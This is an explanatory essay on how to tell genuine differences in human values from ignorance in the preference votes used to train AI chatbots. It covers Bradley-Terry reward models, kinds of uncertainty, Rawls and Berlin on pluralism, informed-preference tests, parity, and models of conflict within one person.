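# Telling genuine differences in human values from ignorance about them

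## What can lie behind a split vote

Companies that build AI chatbots use human judgement to shape the chatbots' answers. A common method is to show a person two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and repeat this thousands of times with many people. Researchers call these people, who are usually paid, annotators, and call their recorded choices preference data. Annotators often disagree. Some of this disagreement is genuine pluralism, meaning that the annotators value different things and would still disagree if they shared the relevant facts, understood the question and had reflected on it. In other cases the disagreement comes from ignorance somewhere in the process: an annotator missed a fact, the question had two readings, or the developer collected too few votes to know what people think. The recorded votes can look identical in all these cases, but an AI should respond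 to them differently, since a clarifying question may clear up a misreading but does little for a moral divide.

A user once promised her father that she would never put him in a nursing home. He now has dementia, caring for him is wearing her out, and she asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to break the promise. Answer A tells her that the promise still binds her and suggests ways to get help at home. Answer B tells her that she may break it, because no promise can require this much. Half the annotators prefer A and half prefer B. At least five situations could produce that vote, alone or in combination.

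### Five ways to get an even split

The annotators may form two stable camps, which is what people usually mean by a divided public. Half of them think a promise to a parent holds even when keeping it requires a great sacrifice, the other half disagrees, and each annotator would give the same answer next month.

A vote may also split because every annotator is torn between the two answers and picks A on one day and B on another. Moral judgements do shift in this way. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) gave participants the same six sacrificial dilemmas (whether to sacrifice some people to save others) twice, six to eight days apart. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% of participants crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale between the two sessions.

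A study of kidney allocation gives some idea of how much of a split vote comes from steady disagreement and how much from people changing their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of the pairs in every session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two experiments had 52 participants in the analysis. In one pair, the first patient stood to gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years; the second stood to gain twenty years, had no dependants and had waited three. (They also differed in weight and expected working hours.) The choices split 52.9% to 47.1%, yet the average participant chose the patient they usually chose 86.4% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin at each of twenty presentations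 would score about 59% on this measure, because it counts whichever patient that person happened to pick more often. So much of the near-even split came from people who consistently favoured one patient, and a noticeable part came from people who switched. On the controversial pairs, some participants always chose the same patient, while others chose each patient half the time, the lowest stability the measure allows.

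Some annotators may have no preference. They may find both answers equally good, or be unable to weigh a promise against exhaustion. If the form has only two buttons, they press one of them, and their answer looks like any other vote. A third button for "no preference" makes these cases visible. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey about dilemmas in which a self-driving car must swerve or continue, included this option, and respondents chose it in nearly one scenario in five. The researchers found no feature of the scenarios that predicted this. They could not say whether particular respondents consistently lacked a preference in particular cases or whether chance played a part in how people decided.

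Forced answers and wavering are hard to distinguish. Participants in the kidney study could only choose one patient or the other, and on the controversial pairs they changed their answers more often when the two patients scored closer together in a statistical model of that participant's priorities. This association is partly built in, because the repeated answers were also used to fit the model. Even taken at face value, it has two possible explanations, since a participant facing such a close choice may be torn or may not mind which patient is chosen.

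The annotators may also share the same values but differ in what they believe, or in how they understood the task. Suppose half of them think that people with dementia decline faster after a move to a nursing home and the other half do not. They will vote differently while caring about the same things. Or suppose half took "better" to mean the sounder moral advice, and half took it to mean the kinder and more practical reply. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's answer but does not reach the model. It gives the real example of a public dataset in which annotators judged some comparisons by how helpful the answers were and others by how harmless they were. Anyone who pools the two loses track of which standard applied. The term also covers varied tastes and noisy choices,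 so finding hidden context does not by itself identify the cause of a split vote.

People can keep misreading a task in the same way. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) caution that if the same people still disagree when they answer again, this may reflect their values or only their different interpretations of the task.

Last, the even split may not exist outside the sample. If 70% of the population would prefer A and four randomly chosen people vote, they will split 2–2 about a quarter of the time.

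### How votes become scores

Developers use preference data most prominently in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people wrote. They then use preference data to train a reward model, which gives each answer to a request a single score for quality. Finally, using these scores in place of annotators' judgments, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

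Getting from votes to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that someone picks A over B depends only on the difference between the scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 1/2 chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 0.73, and a lead of three points raises it to about 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can only determine the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues note. Two answers with equal scores may both be excellent or both be bad.

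Training looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B), σ(d) for the chance that the formula assigns to A, and p for the share of votes that went to A. The average loss on this pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, at a gap of d = ln(p / (1 − p)). The best gap is about 0.85 if 70% of the votes went to A, and zero if the votes split evenly.

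This calculation uses nothing about the vote except p. With two camps, p is 1/2 because half the annotators always choose A and half never do. With waverers, it is 1/2 because each of them chooses A half the time. Forced answers give 1/2 if people without a preference press each button equally often, and a disputed fact does if beliefs about it divide evenly. A sample of four can also give 1/2 by luck. In every case the reward model scores A and B equally, so the difference between their scores doesn't push the language model towards either answer.

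Some information can be lost before any fitting begins. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues let people mark two options as equally good or say they could not compare them. They stored "equally good" as half a vote for each side, which has the same effect on the fitted scores as one vote each way, and left the incomparable pairs out of the database. They also assumed a flat 10% chance that a person answers at random. These shortcuts were sensible at the time, because the annotators were judging one- to two-second clips of video games and simulated robots, where moral disagreement can hardly have come up. On the nursing-home question, the same shortcuts would discard much of what one wants to know.

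The formula yields equal scores when training is free to fit one pair on its own. But a real reward model is a neural network that must score many answers, and patterns from other pairs, such as a general bonus for longer answers, carry over. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that standard reward models often scored one answer clearly higher on pairs that had divided the annotators, with gaps similar to those on pairs where people agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on each annotator's vote instead of the majority choice, so in practice the scores may not show that there was a split.

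### Two kinds of uncertainty, and why neither is pluralism

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a way that seems to fit this problem. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data or a better model could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that remains, given a fixed set of inputs, however much data of the same kind one collects. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone might put the chances at fifty-fifty in both cases, but could look up the answer only for the word.

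A single probability does not distinguish genuine differences in values from ignorance about them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias. Averaging over every possible bias gives a prediction of 1/2 for the unknown coin, the same as for the fair one. Likewise, a prediction of 1/2 for each of answers A and B could rest on ten thousand evenly divided votes or on no relevant data.

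For a model that receives only the request and the two answers, aleatoric uncertainty is all the variation in votes that remains once these inputs are known. It includes variation from the two camps, from the waverers, and from people who pressed a button because they had to. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore not the same as pluralism, and epistemic uncertainty is not the same as ignorance in general. A high aleatoric estimate for the nursing-home question means that votes on it will keep varying, whether or not anyone's values differ.

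Ignorance is also hard to classify as epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, because it may be the annotators' own. If developers collect enough votes for the model to predict the split exactly, no epistemic uncertainty about the votes remains. But if half the annotators were wrong about what happens to people with dementia in nursing homes, the model reproduces the effect of their mistake. This variation is aleatoric relative to the model's inputs, even though one sentence of accurate information might have changed the vote.

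Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on the inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of data points overlap when one feature is measured but separate cleanly when another is added. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are not absolute but depend on the setting. For the nursing-home vote, the obvious feature to add is the annotator's identity. The disagreement between the camps is irreducible until that feature is added, which makes the votes predictable in principle without any change in people's values. The remaining uncertainty is largely epistemic, since the model must still learn from a few votes per person which camp each one belongs to. Researchers also dispute the definitions, as ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* documents.

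### What more votes can settle

Of the five causes, only the small sample goes away with more votes of the same kind. How many votes that takes is a matter of arithmetic. Treat the annotators as random draws from the population, and suppose that before the vote every possible population share for A was equally likely (statisticians call this a uniform prior). After a votes for A and b votes for B, the population share follows a Beta(a + 1, b + 1) distribution, a standard curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its middle 95% gives these ranges:

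| Votes for A and for B | 95% interval for the share of the population that prefers A |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 200 and 200 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

A 2–2 vote is thus compatible with a large majority in either direction. Such votes can occur in practice, because four annotators judged each pair in MultiPref, one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined.

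The intervals are valid only if the annotators are a fair sample. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. More votes from the same customers would narrow the interval around a share that misrepresents students in general.

If the sampling is fair and the vote is 200–200, the population is close to evenly divided, but we still don't know why. Saravanan and colleagues construct three worlds that all produce the votes of a fair coin. In the first, all annotators are alike and answer at random. In the second, half always choose A and half always choose B. In the third, nobody has a preference, and they pick at random because the form requires a choice. Anonymous two-way votes would look the same in all three worlds, no matter how many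 were collected. This is a mathematical result from a workshop paper whose experiments use only synthetic data. It assumes that people without a preference pick either side equally often. If their guessing were lopsided or its pattern unknown, the votes would be even less informative.

Votes on more pairs of answers may not supply the missing information. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026), a paper in social choice theory (the study of how groups reach collective decisions), shows that some established measures of disagreement cannot be calculated from pairwise comparisons alone. They require data such as how often each of three options comes first. Even those data would describe how people disagree more than why. If half the annotators consistently misread the nursing-home question in the same way, the votes would look exactly like those of two moral camps.

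## When a difference in values counts as genuine

Counting votes cannot show whether a disagreement reflects two moral camps or a shared misreading, so we need another standard for calling it genuine. Philosophers have long worked on such standards, mostly under the name "pluralism". But they use that word for at least three different claims, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

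### Three claims called pluralism

The minimal claim is that people differ. A survey with fair sampling can confirm that they disagree, for example over the daughter's nursing-home promise, without showing what causes the disagreement.

The political philosopher John Rawls made a stronger claim. He argued that in a free society, people who reason carefully and in good faith will keep holding incompatible religious, philosophical and moral views. He called this reasonable pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* traces such disagreement to the normal functioning of human reasoning under fairly good conditions, so irrationality, prejudice and self-interest cannot explain all of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes the disagreement as "effectively permanent".

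Why would careful people fail to converge? Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, credits what he calls the burdens of judgment. He had listed six of them in *Political Liberalism* (1993):

- The evidence is complex and conflicting, which makes it hard to assess.
- People who agree on which considerations matter may still give them different weights.
- All concepts are somewhat vague, so hard cases call for interpretation.
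- How people assess evidence and weigh values depends on the whole course of their lives, and in a modern society these lives differ widely.
- There are often different kinds of moral considerations on both sides of a question, which makes an overall assessment difficult.
- No set of institutions has room for every value, so people must select among values they cherish, and some of these decisions may have no clear answer.

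Rawls's list of sources of reasonable disagreement includes more than differences in values. Conflicting evidence is a form of ignorance, which research might reduce. Two careful people who share every value can therefore disagree reasonably in Rawls's sense because the studies on nursing homes conflict. Vague concepts cause misreadings that a clearer question might remove. Differences in how people weigh considerations come closest to what people usually mean by a difference in values. Genuine pluralism is a narrower idea than reasonable disagreement, because it covers only differences that remain when people share the facts and the question is clear.

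Rawls drew up the list for a political purpose. According to the *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* entry *Burdens of judgment* (2015), the burdens help people resist the temptation to treat their own doctrine as sufficient grounds for coercing those who reject it. People can accept that purpose without thinking that all the doctrines are equally correct. Rawls also didn't want people to declare a disagreement permanent too quickly. In *Justice as Fairness*, he says that a task of political philosophy is to look for agreement beneath a dispute and, if there is none, at least to try to narrow the dispute. Leif Wenar objected in 1995 that many religious believers could not accept Rawls's account of the burdens, because their faith teaches that the truth is open to anyone who seeks it sincerely.

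In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued that human beings pursue many ultimate ends, that these ends collide, and that no common measure settles every collision. Liberty can conflict with equality, and justice with mercy. The encyclopedia entry *Ethical Pluralism* adds that such values have no stable ranking, and that someone forced to choose between them may have to sacrifice something morally important.

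The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* remarks on the ambiguities and obscurities in Berlin's view, which is usually known as value pluralism. Tutor de Ureta (2019) distinguishes incompatible ends from incommensurable ones. Two ends are incompatible if nobody can realise both fully, although a compromise may be possible. They are incommensurable if a conflict between them has more than one valid, rational solution. The daughter who promised to keep her father at home might deal with the incompatibility through a compromise, such as paying for help on some days. If the values are also incommensurable, keeping the promise and breaking it could both be rational.

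Value pluralism can be true even where nobody disagrees. Every annotator might be torn between the promise and the daughter's health, and all might resolve the conflict the same way. Value pluralism could also be false in a deeply divided society, if everything of value comes down to happiness and people disagree about what makes anyone happy.

A critic in the Mises Review, writing about John Gray's reading of Berlin, argues that experience may show that we cannot settle a conflict of values, but cannot show that nothing would settle it. This is a difficulty for any attempt to establish value pluralism from data. If an annotator hesitates for an hour over the nursing-home question, that is evidence that we cannot settle it, but very little evidence that nothing would.

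### Would the difference survive more information?

Several philosophers have tried to separate what people really want from what they want because of some mistake. Their proposals also suggest that a difference in values between two people is genuine if it would remain once both had accurate facts, reasoned soundly and reflected.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a test of desires that he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person repeatedly and vividly considers the facts relevant to a desire, and the desire counts as rational if it survives. Brandt ruled out praise, punishment and moral language because he wanted only the facts to influence the desire. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences that people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with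 the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as malice and envy, which is a moral judgement and doesn't correct anyone's mistakes.

In essays from 1986, Peter Railton first imagined a fully informed version of a person, then asked what that version would want the actual, less informed person to want. The second step matters because knowledge changes what a person needs. A fully informed daughter would have no use for an introductory book on dementia, but she would want her actual self to read one.

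Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these wishes converged. He added that the extrapolation might not give a clear answer even for one person, either because the result is unpredictable or random, which he called "spread", or because the person's wishes contradict each other, which he called "muddle".

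The test works well in simple cases. Suppose Maria prefers the answer that tells the daughter to keep her promise, because she thinks people with dementia decline faster in nursing homes. Tom thinks they don't, and he prefers the answer that releases the daughter from the promise. If they agree once both have accurate information, their earlier disagreement was not a genuine difference in values. If Maria says the promise would bind the daughter even if her father did just as well in a home, their values may genuinely differ.

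Agreement can be as misleading as disagreement, because people who give the same answer may hold different values. Maria and Tom might both uphold the promise because they believe that nursing homes are harmful. If they learned that nursing homes are not harmful, Tom might change his answer while Maria kept hers, which would show that they had valued different things all along. A developer who looks for genuine pluralism only where votes split will miss cases like this.

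One objection to the test is that its result may depend on the order in which people learn the facts, since nobody takes them all in at once. Someone who spends a week with exhausted carers and then meets lonely nursing-home residents may end up with a different view from someone who meets the residents first. How a fact is presented matters too. David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that people can represent the same fact in different ways, and that some of these may move them more than others. For example, a mortality figure and a film about one man's last months may contain much the same information about the risk of dying in care but affect people differently.

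The natural reply is to call a preference informed only if the person would reach it under every reasonable order of learning the facts. Ten facts allow more than 3.6 million orders, so nobody could check them all, but an experimenter could assign a few at random and see whether the order makes a difference. If it does, the person may have no single informed preference on the question, which is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by spread. The test is then inconclusive, and it would be a mistake to record whichever preference came out as the person's real one.

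The worry that idealisation replaces a person's values with somebody else's is harder to answer. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed version of a person might differ from her so much that its wishes would have no authority for her. Information can also change what a person cares about as well as correct her beliefs. A volunteer who reads a thousand files on elderly patients may become numb to the patients, and we would hardly say that her new indifference shows what she valued before. Even the demand for reflection is not neutral. Some people think that a good daughter would refuse to weigh a promise to a parent against her own comfort at all, so a procedure that requires her to weigh them already favours the opposing view.

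Railton's second step helps a little, since the informed self gives advice and the actual self remains the one whose good is in question. But if the adviser has become a stranger, it is unclear why the advice should count. Very little idealisation seems to leave ordinary mistakes in the result, while a great deal of it seems to give a result that no longer reflects the person. Correcting a false belief about dementia care looks safe, but predicting what someone would want after a century of thought does not, and no one could check the prediction.

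### When a surviving difference may still be a mistake

Suppose Maria and Tom pass every reasonable version of the test and still disagree. A moral realist, who thinks that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone believes, can reply that at least one of them is wrong, and that their disagreement may therefore come from ignorance of a moral fact. Facts and reflection correct many errors but perhaps not all. Both may have grown up with a bias that neither can detect, or one of them may lack some sensitivity that the question requires. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery even though he was reflective and well informed by the standards of his time.

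Relativists deny that there is any such fact to miss. Gilbert Harman, for example, argued in the 1970s that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a moral framework, much as a body is moving or at rest only relative to a frame of reference. Maria's judgement that breaking the promise would be wrong and Tom's that it would be permissible can then both be true, each relative to its own framework. The drawback is that the two judgements no longer seem to contradict each other. If Maria means "wrong by my standards" and Tom means "permissible by mine", each could accept what the other says.

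Some philosophers defend the possibility of "faultless disagreement", which Max Kölbel described in 2004 as a case in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither is at fault. Disputes about taste are the usual example. The obvious objection is that either breaking the promise would be wrong, and Tom is mistaken, or it wouldn't be, and Maria is. Defenders answer that this objection depends on a neutral standpoint from which to say who is mistaken, and that no such standpoint exists. Each person is mistaken only from the other's perspective. On this account the two views still conflict, since nobody can consistently accept both, but many philosophers doubt that it is more than a complicated way of saying that each side thinks the other is wrong.

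Charles Stevenson had offered a simpler solution in the 1930s and 1940s by distinguishing disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people who agree on every fact may still disagree in attitude, because they want different things to happen and cannot both have their way. This distinction gives AI developers most of what they need, since Maria and Tom want the chatbot to give different advice whatever the truth about moral facts.

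So a difference that survives the test is a genuine difference in what people value, though one side may still be right. The realist's objection affects what an AI should do about the difference, because an AI that took moral realism seriously would need a rule for acting under moral uncertainty.

### Two careers and a small pay rise

The informed-preference test assumes that each person ends up with a definite preference. Berlin's view implies that this can fail, and the best-known reason for thinking that it does fail is the small-improvement argument. Nadia has two offers. She can join an orchestra as a cellist or train as a midwife. She knows a great deal about both lives, has thought about them for months, and judges that neither is better than the other. One might conclude that the two careers are equally good for her. The argument shows why this is doubtful:

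1. The orchestra job is not better than midwifery, and midwifery is not better than the orchestra job.
2. The orchestra now offers £500 a year more. The job with the raise is better than the same job without it.
3. The better-paid orchestra job is still not better than midwifery.
4. If the original two careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, and the raise would have settled the matter.
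5. So they were not equally good.

If the steps hold, none of the three familiar relations (better, worse, equal) applies to the two careers. By contrast, a buyer who hesitates between two identical jars of jam at the same price is merely indifferent, and a penny off either jar would decide the choice.

An epistemicist rejects the argument at its first and third steps. On this view, Nadia does not know which career is better, and she has confused "I can't tell that it is better" with "it isn't better". Similarly, someone looking at two distant hills may be unable to tell which is taller, even after someone else piles a metre of stones on one of them, although one hill is taller. This reading is attractive because it keeps decision theory's usual assumption that any two options have a definite order. But many people find it hard to believe, as the epistemicist must, that there is an exact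 salary at which the orchestra becomes the better career and that Nadia has missed it despite knowing both jobs and her own tastes thoroughly.

On the second reading, the careers are incomparable, so there is no fact about which is better overall, and more information would not produce one. Joseph Raz took this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He treated it as the mark of incomparability that a small improvement to one option does not decide the choice.

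Ruth Chang thinks this conclusion is premature. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she defended a fourth relation, "on a par", which holds between two options that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Applied to Nadia's case, her argument starts with a terrible midwifery job, with brutal hours and hardly any pay. The orchestra is clearly better than that job, so the two are comparable. A series of small improvements then turns the terrible job into the one Nadia has actually been offered. Chang argues that a small improvement in one respect can't make two comparable options incomparable, so the orchestra and the real midwifery job are also comparable. Given the small-improvement argument, the relation between them must be something other than better, worse or equal.

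The weak point is the claim about small steps. The same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Chang saw the resemblance and argued that her case is different, but not everyone agrees. John Broome proposes instead that "better than" is vague, so for a range of salaries it is neither true nor false that the orchestra is the better career.

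The readings lead to different advice. If Nadia is ignorant, she should find out more, for example by spending a week on a maternity ward. If the options are incomparable, more facts won't help, and she may as well pick either. If they are on a par, Chang holds that Nadia can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason she did not have before.

### The three readings in AI design

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) applied this debate to the design of AI systems, focusing on vagueness about what it means for a system to be safe. They keep epistemicism and incomparability as readings of that vagueness, but their third reading is "semantic indeterminism", and they use Chang's parity to describe the general situation that designers face. They connect each reading with a kind of feedback that its supporters tend to prefer.

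If people's values have a definite structure that we don't yet know, as epistemicism holds, it makes sense to infer that structure from their behaviour. This is called preference learning. Dobbe and colleagues say that much of the research on aligning AI with human values takes this approach, including Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should begin uncertain about human preferences and learn them from what people do. They object that behavioural signals are sometimes sparse, and that collecting them would sometimes mean surveillance or manipulation.

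If values are incomparable, in the sense that no scheme can represent them all, any specification will leave out some people's values. Those people may have good reason to refuse the system altogether, as some critics do with facial recognition. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can lead to a better arrangement. According to semantic indeterminism, a concept such as fairness is only as definite as a community's agreement about how to use the word. Dobbe and colleagues link this view to the many statistical definitions of bias that developers use to check whether a system's outcomes are equitable. In their view, relying on these definitions postpones the disagreement and leaves it to designers or users.

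Their distinction between normative uncertainty and normative indeterminacy resembles the one between ignorance and genuine pluralism. Normative uncertainty concerns features of the environment that a system must learn in order to behave well. Normative indeterminacy means that no prior standard or consensus exists, so there is nothing yet to learn. For indeterminacy, they recommend deliberation with the people affected, channels for dissent throughout development, and the option of not building the system. These decisions can look technical. For example, a developer who chooses which features of a patient an allocation system will record also decides which values the system can take into account.

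The argument is conceptual and includes no experiment. It also changes the meaning of parity, as Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge. Chang's hard choices arise for one person or authority weighing options, whereas theirs arise among stakeholders with different interests and unequal power. This extension could cause some confusion. If Maria firmly prefers one design and Tom firmly prefers another, neither faces options that are on a par. They have a political conflict that calls for a fair procedure, whereas Nadia's problem would remain even if she were the only person in the world.

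### One person with several authoritative rankings

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model Nadia's kind of conflict mathematically. They consider a person who is helping to design an automated decision rule, such as one that allocates kidneys. In their model she has several rankings of the possible rules, called priorities, rather than the single ranking that is usually assumed. One priority might rank rules by how many lives they save, another by whether they protect her family. Each priority is complete, has authority for her, and has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

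When she compares two options, the model keeps the considerations on each side separate. Write s⁺ for the weighted sum of everything that favours the first option and s⁻ for the weighted sum of everything that favours the second. Two quantities then describe her state of mind:

V = s⁺ + s⁻ and D = s⁺ − s⁻

The valence, V, measures how much is at stake for her in total, and the decisiveness, D, measures how far one side outweighs the other. Two thresholds, t and c, separate three possible states. If V is below t, she is indifferent, because nothing she cares about is at issue. If V is at least t but the size of D is less than c × V, she is in conflict. Otherwise she has a decided preference.

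This model reproduces the small-improvement pattern. In an illustrative case, music gives the orchestra a pull of 0.30 on Nadia, usefulness to others gives midwifery the same pull, and the pay rise is worth 0.03, with t at 0.02 and c at 0.2.

| Comparison | s⁺ | s⁻ | V | Size of D needed for a decision | Actual D | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra or midwifery | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0 | Conflict |
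| Orchestra with the raise or midwifery | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.126 | 0.03 | Conflict |
| Orchestra with the raise or without it | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.03 | Decided |

The raise decides the choice between two versions of the same job, where nothing counts against it, but it has little effect on a choice with strong considerations on both sides. With these numbers, the raise would have to be worth 0.15, five times as much, for Nadia to choose the orchestra.

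The model does not settle which philosophical reading is right. An epistemicist could point out that the weights still define a total for every option, and could call the option with the larger total better. Flanigan and Si explicitly decline to say that the person most prefers the rule with the highest total. They use the total to measure how much a learning method has lost.

Suppose Nadia must answer each comparison many times. She takes the raise 99 times in 100 when only pay differs, and picks at random whenever she is in conflict. A Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a single score, can't describe her. She chooses evenly between midwifery and the original orchestra job, so their scores must be equal. Her 99% preference for the raise puts the better-paid orchestra job about 4.6 points above the original, so it should also beat midwifery 99% of the time, but she chooses it only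 half the time. If all three pairs occur equally often, the best-fitting scores give the raise an 81% chance when only pay differs, instead of 99%. They give the better-paid orchestra job a 68% chance against midwifery, and midwifery a 68% chance against the original orchestra job, instead of 50% for each. Under this model Nadia's choices look inconsistent, though she has made no mistake about the jobs or her own values.

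Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar score-based models are special cases of their own model in which both thresholds are zero and each case can be judged on its own. When the thresholds are zero, indifference and conflict cannot occur, and any hesitation appears as noise around a decided preference. They also simulated people who resolve their conflicts at random, with a bias, or by a fixed order of priorities, and applied a learning method that assumed ordinary noise. The method's losses were large on some measures and modest on others.

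Apparent inconsistency can also come from priorities that concern the whole rule. Suppose someone who cares about equality has to decide whether Ana or Ben should receive each of two equally valuable goods. She wants Ana and Ben to get one each, so she can't say who should get the first good until she knows who will get the second. If Ben gets the second, Ana should get the first, and vice versa. In the model, these two possibilities have equal and opposite effects on her choice, so they cancel out. If she is forced to answer about the first good alone, she chooses at random, and her answers look the same as those of someone who doesn't care about the allocation.

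Suppose a person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and favouring Ana, a relative, a weight of 0.1. Equality cancels out in every comparison, so the person's answers show only the family preference, and a standard learner would conclude that Ana should get both goods. By the person's own weights, that rule scores 0.10, while giving one good to each would score 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels exactly, no learner can recover its weight from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The exact cancellation depends on a very symmetrical example, and many real priorities will leave some trace, but a learner that treats each case separately may misread it. If a person wants Ana to have very slightly more than half in the long run, they will lean towards her in each comparison, and the learner will again give her everything.

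There is some evidence that people do feel such conflicts. Flanigan and Si studied transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney-allocation choices. They coded the transcripts, by hand and with a language model, for signs of indecision such as going back and forth, hedging and discomfort. At least one sign appeared for 18 of the 20 people, and 8 people showed signs in two or more of the three choices. One participant had to choose between ten more years for a patient with a dependant and twenty for a patient without, much the same trade-off as in the kidney pair that split almost evenly. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. That sounds more like conflict than indifference. But people who don't know enough would probably also hedge and correct themselves, so the counts are better evidence that the decisions were difficult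 than of why they were difficult.

### What a method would have to measure

A statistical method can establish plain disagreement from a fair sample and enough votes. To establish persistent disagreement, it also needs a record of who gave which answer and a second round of answers from the same people.

Ordinary preference data does not record how people would answer under the better conditions that genuine pluralism requires. A method needs answers given with and without the relevant facts, either from the same people before and after they learn them or from randomly assigned groups. It should also vary the order of the facts. Suppose the persistent part of the variation in answers falls from 0.20 to 0.12 after people read an accurate summary on dementia care. The remaining 0.12 is a candidate for genuine pluralism, though another fact might reduce it further, or raise it by exposing differences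 that a shared false belief had hidden. For reasonable pluralism in Rawls's sense, a method would also need a measure of how well people reasoned that did not depend on which answer they reached. Statistical methods cannot determine whether the remaining disagreement contains a moral error.

Conflict within one person calls for different data. The method has to measure the pull of each option separately, since a single net score could be zero both for a person with strong reasons on each side and for a person with none. It could include offering small improvements to see whether they tip the choice, letting people report that they are torn or indifferent, and asking about whole policies as well as single cases. If Nadia's hesitation ends after a week on the maternity ward, ignorance was probably the cause. If it outlasts both the visit and the pay rise, incomparability and parity become more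 plausible, but her choices may never show which of the two it is. On Chang's view, Nadia could commit herself to midwifery and choose it steadily from then on, but someone who picked it arbitrarily and stuck with it out of habit would make the same choices.

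## What comparisons reveal, and what repeated questions and abstentions add

Preference data often contain only a request, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Developers can learn more by asking the same person some questions twice and by offering a "no preference" button. How much either change adds depends on what ordinary comparisons already reveal.

### What ordinary comparisons contain

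Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records themselves and do not assume that people choose by hidden scores. For each request and each pair of answers, they look at

chance that A beats B = (how often A beat B) / (how often A beat B + how often B beat A)

and treat these chances as the preference information that the data encode. On the nursing-home question, the chance is simply the share of votes for A.

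A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce these shares only if each answer can be assigned a positive number h such that, for every pair A and B, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins equals h(A)/h(B). Pukdee and colleagues prove that such numbers always exist when the winner and the loser of each comparison come independently from two separate pools. A developer can arrange this by having one model write good answers and another write bad ones, but when people choose the winners, such numbers may not exist.

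When no scores fit the shares exactly, training picks the scores whose predictions come closest, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. In Nadia's case, with all three pairs of jobs equally common, the fitted scores gave the better-paid orchestra job a 68% chance of being chosen over midwifery, instead of the true 50%. If the developer asks about the pay rise ten times as often as about each of the other two pairs, the 68% becomes 83%, even though Nadia answers each question as before.

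Vote shares also don't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1.5 points on the Bradley-Terry scale and 40% prefer B by 3.7 points. The votes split almost exactly 50–50, yet the average score is about 0.6 points higher for B. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), no method can learn the average score from anonymous comparisons when people's preferences differ.

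### Three quantities behind one vote

Saravanan and colleagues take the vote share on a single question as given and work out which populations could have produced it. In their model, each annotator has a stable type, which includes any lasting influence on their answers, such as values, a habitual reading of the instructions or a taste for a certain style. The type sets the probabilities that the annotator will prefer A (scored +1), prefer B (scored −1) or have no strict preference (scored 0) each time the question comes up, so the same annotator's preference can vary between repeats.

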